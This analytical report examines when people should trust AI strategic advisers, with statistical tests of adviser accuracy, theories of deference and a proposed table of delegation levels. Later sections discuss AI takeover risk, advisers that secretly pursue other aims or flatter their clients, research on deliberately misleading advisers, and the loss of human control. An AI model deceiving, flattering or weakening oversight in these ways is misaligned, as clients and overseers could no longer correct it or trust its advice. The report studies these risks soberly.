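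Gans concludes that credibility and formal authority can substitute for each other. Managers will tend to agree with an AI strategist where there is plenty of data, so it needs little formal authority over them. They will disagree with it more when a decision depends on judgment, which makes that authority more valuable. Gans therefore recommends giving an AI different amounts of authority over different kinds of decision, and increasing its authority as it proves effective.

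Gans's model is a thought experiment and uses no data. He assumes that AI is strong where data is rich and lacks credibility where judgment matters. His example is Data, the android in *Star Trek*, whose crew doubt him because he doesn't explain his orders. Chatbots rarely have that problem. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, AI made recommendations more convincing on a question that it got wrong, and a third of Charter's executives say they trust AI over themselves. A company's managers may therefore believe AI too readily on questions of judgment, the reverse of the problem Gans describes. They would then all move in the same wrong direction, and the benefits of coordination could hide the mistake for some time.

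### Whether reliance follows reliability

People rely on AI appropriately if they follow it more where it is more accurate, but so far there is little sign that they do this well. A consultant could not easily see that GPT-4 would be good at planning a shoe and bad at choosing a brand, because the tasks seemed about equally hard. The entrepreneurs in Kenya could learn from their own sales figures, and some still picked advice that hurt them, although two and a half months of a small shop's sales is poor feedback.

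These experiments mostly used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which made more mistakes than current models. Better models will reduce the harm from trusting AI too much on questions it can answer, but they won't necessarily help people recognise which questions are beyond it. Mistakes may also become harder to notice as they become rarer. The most direct test of whether people adjust their reliance to an adviser's accuracy would be to give some people a more accurate adviser than others and track their reliance over months of results. None of these experiments did this, but a company could do it with its own routine forecasts.

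Learning to spot bad advice would not be enough if people used it anyway. In the Charter survey, 81% of executives said they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it, compared with 71% of other workers. But executives were 3.3 times as likely as other workers to use output they doubted. Elliott thinks this is because they are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake.

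## What evidence would justify trusting an AI adviser

Executives who use AI output they doubt are relying on it without trusting it. Relying on something means planning on the assumption that it will work, as a company does with its accounting software. Trust requires more than reliability. In *Credible LLMs*, Löschke (2025) uses the philosopher Katherine Hawley's formula "reliability plus X" and notes that X usually means goodwill. For example, a client who trusts a consultant expects good advice partly because she thinks the consultant cares what happens to her.

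Löschke believes that AI systems don't care about anything, so they can't be trustworthy in this sense. He suggests asking for credibility as well, which requires knowledge of a field and an orientation towards the truth. A credible model would not steer users by how it presents information, tell them what they want to hear or claim expertise it lacks. Testers can check for all of this, but nobody can observe goodwill directly, even in a human consultant.

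Credibility may be too narrow a standard for strategic advice. Löschke distinguishes a credible adviser, who supplies information from one field that bears on a decision, from a trustworthy adviser, who considers everything that matters to the client. A board asking whether to fire its chief executive wants the second kind of adviser.

Goodwill also gives a client reason to expect good advice in situations unlike those in the adviser's track record. A consultant who cares about the client, for example, will probably mention missing pension accounts even if nobody asked about them. A client of an AI adviser needs some other reason for that expectation.

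### Whether to replace one's own reasons

A client also has to decide what to do with her own opinion after hearing the adviser's. Some philosophers hold that an authority's verdict should replace her own reasons entirely, a view called preemptionism. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) explains the main argument for it, which is about track records. Suppose an adviser answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the client answers 60% correctly, independently of each other. They will disagree on 44% of questions, and the adviser will be right about 73% of those. If the client always follows the adviser, she will be right 80% of the time. If she settles disagreements by tossing a coin, she will be right only 70% of the time.

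Lange rejects preemptionism for AI in favor of a total-evidence view, in which the client treats the adviser's verdict as a weighty reason and combines it with her own. He worries that a system's good record will lead people to assume it has considered everything the client knows, when it may not have. He also objects that someone who replaces her reasons with an unexplained output no longer understands the matter. That objection applies more to a program that reads X-rays than to a language model, which will give reasons on request, although they may not be the real ones.

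The total-evidence view gives better results only if people can tell when they know better than the adviser. Suppose that in one case out of ten the client knows something important that the adviser doesn't, and in those cases she is right 95% of the time and the adviser 50%. If she overrides the adviser only then, her accuracy rises from 80% to 84.5%. But if she also wrongly thinks she has special knowledge in another two cases out of ten, where she is right 60% of the time, and overrides the adviser in those too, her accuracy falls back to just under 80%. The experiments with consultants and Kenyan entrepreneurs give little reason to assume that people can tell these cases apart.

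Lange's own rule is close to preemptionism with exceptions. The user defers by default, but withholds deference if

- the question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system
- the system shows bias or keeps making errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has reasons that the system probably missed.

These exceptions would cover nearly all strategic decisions, because nobody has validated an AI adviser on mergers, for example, and managers usually have information the AI wasn't given. Lange thinks few current systems qualify for default deference in any field. He thinks the closest are narrow systems for reading medical images that have been through rigorous clinical trials.

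Löschke also favours the total-evidence view for AI because he thinks it is the only way to keep meaningful human control. This is a reason for people to stay in charge, but it isn't evidence that they will decide more accurately.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research, 2026) argues that AI systems people consult for knowledge should be demonstrably competent, behave honestly and humbly, and make claims that others can prove wrong. To meet the last requirement, an adviser would have to show its evidence, explain how it weighed conflicting evidence, and state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.

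For example, an adviser that recommends the Italian joint venture to the German grocery chain could add that the plan is a mistake if the partner's profit margins turn out to be below 4%, or if the first ten shops miss their sales targets within a year. The board could then check the advice long before the five-year results.

### Why a record of large decisions is too slow

The most direct evidence of competence would be a record of large decisions that turned out well, but such a record takes far too long to build. In the Kickstarter tournament, the best model put 79% of pairs in the right order and the best investor 67%. Suppose two strategic advisers differ by as much. The number of independent decisions each must make before a test is likely to detect the difference is

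*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²*,

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two accuracy rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of finding a real difference. With 0.79 and 0.67, *n* is about 210. A company that makes five large decisions a year would need 42 years, and it would have replaced the model many times by then.

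If the two advisers tend to make the same mistakes, having them answer the same questions reduces the number of decisions the test needs. Suppose the better adviser alone is right in 17% of cases and the weaker one alone is right in 5%. The test then needs about 112 decisions, which is still more than 20 years' worth.

Both figures are optimistic because they rest on the assumption that someone can eventually tell which advice was right, and good strategies sometimes fail while bad ones sometimes succeed. If the outcome points to the right answer only 70% of the time, the better adviser will appear right in 61.6% of cases and the weaker one in 56.8%. Telling them apart would then take about 1,640 decisions from each adviser.

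A large consulting firm could collect that many decisions by pooling them across its clients. It would still have to wait years for the outcomes. A recession could also make hundreds of the decisions fail together, and those would count as far fewer independent tests.

### What can stand in for outcomes

A quicker method is to score the forecasts a recommendation depends on. An adviser that recommends keeping the chief executive could forecast whether the largest customer will renew its contract by June, whether sales will fall this quarter and whether a rival will cut its prices. If each decision produces 20 such forecasts, the adviser reaches the required 210 after 11 decisions. But forecasts about one company tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation among them is 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 610 forecasts from 31 decisions.

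Gooen expects any decent AI adviser to forecast in many fields about as well as Metaculus forecasters who spend ten hours on each question. The best systems have probably reached a similar standard on short-range questions. But an adviser can forecast the parts of a problem well and still combine them badly, or leave out the part that matters most. Its forecasting score won't show, for example, that nobody thought to ask whether the market was shrinking.

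He also suggests having a system predict what particular experts would conclude after deliberating. For instance, an adviser could predict a panel's answers to a thousand strategic questions, and the organisers could then pick 30 at random for the panel to study for a week each. Because any question could be picked, the adviser has to answer all of them carefully. The organisers can then measure how well it predicts careful expert judgment without paying for a thousand weeks of study.

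The level of agreement among experts limits this test, and experts who grade strategic advice agree only weakly. Suppose two independent panels give the same answer to a yes-or-no question 70% of the time. If every question is equally contentious, even an AI that always gives the answer most panels would reach will match a given panel only about 82% of the time. A panel can also be unanimous and wrong, as the phone industry was in thinking that smartphones needed physical keyboards.

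Gooen's third proposal is to have an adviser predict how well its answers will compare with those of better AI systems 10 to 40 years later. A future evaluator could use company archives and evidence of what rivals were planning at the time to separate bad advice from bad luck. The delay is an obvious weakness, and it is hard to know whether a later system is better at strategy or just newer, since several newer models did worse at running the battery company. The later evaluator may also have been trained on much of the same text as the adviser and favor the same fashionable strategies. Researchers could try a short version now by having current models grade advice that GPT-4 gave in 2023, though those models' training data may include the outcomes.

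Companies can also build a record without taking any risk. Before each large decision, a company could ask the adviser for a recommendation, seal it unread, decide as usual and compare the two later. Sealing the advice stops anyone from revising it or remembering only the successes. But the company only sees the results of the option it chose.

Randomisation solves this problem for decisions that an organisation makes often. A foundation that awards small grants could ask both the adviser and its staff to choose between pairs of similar applicants, and toss a coin to decide whose choice to fund whenever they disagree. If half of the adviser's choices succeed and 30% of the staff's do, about 90 grants chosen by each would probably reveal the difference. If they disagree about one pair in five, the foundation would need about 900 pairs to produce those 180 grants. No board would choose its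 chief executive at random, so the results would still have to be extended from small decisions to large ones.

In the debate published by Chatterji and colleagues, Csaszar proposes tests based on share prices. These would give quick answers, but a share price on the day of a merger reflects only what investors expect, which may be wrong. He also proposes having experts grade plans, which has the same weakness as any other expert grading.

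Csaszar also wants to test AI advisers for the qualities anyone would look for in a new chief executive, including knowledge of the business, attitude to risk and the ability to reason about causes. In the same debate, Hullman gives a reason for caution about such tests, citing research showing that models can define a concept correctly and then fail to apply it to examples. A model could therefore explain the difference between correlation and causation correctly and still confuse the two when advising on a merger.

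If developers train on these tests, as Csaszar hopes they will, high scores will become less informative, so someone would need to keep a separate set of questions secret.

### From questions with answers to questions without

All of these methods use questions that eventually get some kind of answer. Boards also need advice on questions that never get one, such as whether a different strategy would have served the company better over ten years. The hardest step in justifying trust is inferring skill at these questions from skill at ones that can be checked.

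Suppose an adviser is two standard deviations better at forecasting than the average human expert, and that skill at forecasting and skill at answering uncheckable questions both follow bell curves. If the correlation between the two skills is 0.5, the best guess is that the adviser is one standard deviation better than the average expert at uncheckable questions, with a 12% chance that it is worse than average. If the correlation is 0.2, the best guess falls to 0.4 standard deviations and the chance that it is worse than average rises to 34%.

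Nobody has measured this correlation. It may be fairly high among people, because intelligence and care help with both kinds of question. But developers can train a model specifically on forecasting, which could raise its forecasting scores without improving the rest of its judgment. A correlation measured in people would therefore be a poor guide to the correlation in models.

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden proposes a way to narrow the gap. For events a few days ahead, developers can train models on enormous numbers of examples. For events 1 to 12 months ahead, they have less data, but they can have different systems reason in different ways and see which ways work best. For events more than a year away, Finnveden expects no outcomes to train on, so people would have to grade the reasoning. He would use the 1 to 12 month questions as a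 "lab" for learning which kinds of reasoning deserve high grades.

He wants people to be able to understand the lessons. If analogies with past cases usually mislead forecasters, that is a reason to distrust an analogy in a forecast about 2040. If a 100,000-word prompt improves six-month forecasts and nobody knows why, there is little reason to expect it to improve forecasts about 2040.

Even a lesson that people understand may not apply over longer periods. Suppose a market has a 1% chance each month of changing fundamentally. A forecaster who always predicts no fundamental change will be right 94% of the time over six months but only 30% over ten years. Researchers who studied only six-month forecasts would learn to reward a habit that usually fails over ten years.

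Vintage models, which are trained only on text from before a given date, could help find such failures. Finnveden suggests that developers train models on text in chronological order, so that they can save a version for each date. He recommends starting with small trials, since this order might make the models less capable and a developer would have to commit to it before an expensive training run.

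Researchers can also measure transfer by using some checkable questions as stand-ins for uncheckable ones. They could improve an adviser using business questions that resolve in three months, stop changing it, and then test it on foreign policy questions that resolve in twelve. If it keeps most of its advantage over people, that is some evidence that its skill extends beyond what it practised. Finnveden's essay for Forethought recommends related research on "weak-to-strong generalization", in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. The researchers know the right answers, so they can check whether the stronger model learns them or copies the supervisor's mistakes.

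An adviser could also be capable of answering uncheckable questions well but give misleading answers. To test for this, Finnveden would have a team make AI advisers as subtly misleading as possible about events whose outcomes the researchers can check. If people who consult these advisers make terrible forecasts and notice nothing wrong, they would probably miss deception about the distant future too. He also suggests checking whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after discussing it with an AI, because a score for the adviser alone doesn't measure its effect on the client.

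Another method is to break a long argument into steps that people can check. Suppose a recommendation depends on 50 steps, and a reviewer checks ten at random and recognizes any error in them. If five steps are wrong, she has a 69% chance of finding at least one. If only one is wrong, her chance is 20%, even if that error ruins the whole plan. Spot checks will therefore usually expose a careless adviser but are unlikely to catch a rare, fatal mistake.

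If AI systems come to know more than the people who evaluate them, Marchal and colleagues would have evaluators judge whether the reasoning behind an answer is plausible, testable and consistent, rather than whether the answer is right. This may be the only option left by then, but consistent reasoning can still lead to a false conclusion. Grading on plausibility would also penalise the unconventional strategies that Felin values most.

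### How much to rely on an adviser

A client doesn't have to choose between trusting an adviser completely and ignoring it. How accurate the adviser needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost:

*required accuracy = loss if wrong / (gain if right + loss if wrong)*.

Suppose the grocery chain would gain €500 million by opening 300 Italian stores if the plan is good and lose €1 billion if it is bad (both figures are invented). The chain should follow a recommendation to open them only if the recommendation has at least a 67% chance of being right. At the same loss per store, a failed ten-store trial would lose about €33 million. If the trial would show for certain whether the full plan is good, and the chain would lose €33 million on the trial whatever the result, a 7% chance that the recommendation is right is enough to justify the trial.

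The chain also needs less evidence about its adviser if it runs the trial first. An adviser that was right on 15 of 20 similar questions (75%) could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 51% to 91%. That record is more than enough to justify the trial, but it leaves too much uncertainty to justify 300 stores.

The levels in the table are this report's own synthesis, and no organisation has tested them as a set.

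| What the adviser does | Suitable decisions | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests options and objections | Any, including firing a chief executive | Someone has checked its facts and sums |
| Gives an opinion that people weigh | Large or hard to reverse | Good scored forecasts on similar questions, and advice that doesn't change with the order of the options |
| Decides unless someone has a specific reason to overrule it | Medium-sized and frequent, such as small grants | Better results than staff in a randomised trial, and regular audits |
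| Acts alone | Small and easy to reverse, with quick feedback, such as restocking shelves | A long record at the same task, a spending limit and a way to stop it |

The evidence applies only to the tested version of a model and the scaffold around it. When either changes, the adviser should go back a level until the new version passes the same tests. Some of this retesting can be done quickly with old forecasting questions, but a new randomised trial may take a year.

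Csaszar similarly would use AI where people can verify the outcomes quickly and keep human oversight where the stakes are high and feedback is weak. This puts people where an AI's mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed. However, those people also get weak feedback, so their judgment may be no better than the adviser's. Part of the reason to keep them is that they can stop a plan and be held accountable for it.

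Marchal and colleagues want the public to help decide what error rates are unacceptable before AI systems work alone in fields such as medicine and law. Those professions already license people, but anyone can call themselves a strategy consultant, so an AI strategist has no existing human standard to meet. Gooen expects most prominent human experts would refuse to be tested.

### Whether delegation means losing control

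Even when an adviser is well tested, people must decide how much to delegate to it. Gooen thinks the fear of losing control is often more about words than substance. People already depend on electrical engineers without worrying about the details of their computers, and he expects future generations to give similarly little thought to how their governments work. He thinks the important question is whether delegation serves people's interests, and he accepts that it could go wrong if people were overconfident or the AI secretly pursued other aims.

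The comparison with engineers leaves out that a strategic adviser influences what its client tries to achieve, and that the client may never see whether the advice was good. A computer's owner decides what to use it for, can see whether it works and can buy another. An adviser's client keeps control only if she can still reject the advice and have someone else do the work.

Clients could lose that ability gradually. Lange warns that experts who always defer to AI may lose the skill to check it. He hopes that looking for exceptions to the default will keep them in practice, but has no data showing that it does. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People could then have the formal right to overrule a system without knowing when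 they should.

Some critics worry more about strategic skill itself. One reader of Gooen's essay replied that strategic skill might be the last ability AI needs before it could take over the world, and suggested building more passive systems that people consult for knowledge. Gooen expects the skill to improve gradually and to have limited effects. He guesses that a company with a 10% better strategist might become 5% more effective each year. He thinks developers could keep advisers slow and expensive and give them no power to act. He expects an adviser twice as good as the best human intellectuals to be relatively safe, but is less sure about one a hundred times as good.

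Restricting an AI adviser may not keep its strategic skill out of other systems. The same model can power an adviser in one product and an agent with a bank account in another, so better strategic training could improve both. Even an adviser that can only write memos has considerable power if everybody follows them.

Others hope that good advisers would make AI safer. A system with sound judgment might recognise that letting AI rapidly improve itself is too dangerous and advise governments and companies to slow down. Finnveden thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from avoidable errors by people who don't want one. He would more than halve his estimate of that risk if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it.

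This hope faces several obstacles. Developers have a commercial reason to train models not to criticise AI development. A flattering adviser would tell each company that its own project was safe. Cautious users might slow down while others raced ahead. AI also learns fastest where data is plentiful, so its technical abilities may improve faster than its judgment on long-term strategy. Finally, a call for caution cannot be used as proof of good judgment, because whether caution is right is one of the questions the adviser is supposed to answer.

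In November 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies argued publicly about delegating decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view compare AI to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Mills also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in favour of turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

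Rival executives objected to any such handover, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over their future was "a terrible sales pitch". Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he argued that societies should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, even if autocrats made better decisions, which he doubts. He said the same argument applies to government by AI. He often favours automating tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, but he distinguished these from governing.

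Amodei also said he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models without meaningful human supervision or understanding, and he warned that people may be unable to trust an AI's own research on making AI safe. The Straits Times notes that he did not say where the limit on automation should be. Anthropic's securities filing reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

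Castro suggests that the executives' positions may be closer than they sound, and Amodei argues that all their companies sell products that automate more and more work. But his point about legitimacy differs from the argument about cars, because no safety record could answer it. The comparison with cars is also weak for strategy, because cars drive millions of miles and crashes are easy to recognise, whereas nobody can count how many national strategies each kind of adviser has got wrong.

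Strategic advice also blurs Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks. Drafting a national budget is a task, and a finance minister who asks a model for a draft is still governing. But if the ministry adopts the model's draft every year and no longer employs anyone who could write a different one, the model sets the budget, even though the minister still signs it.
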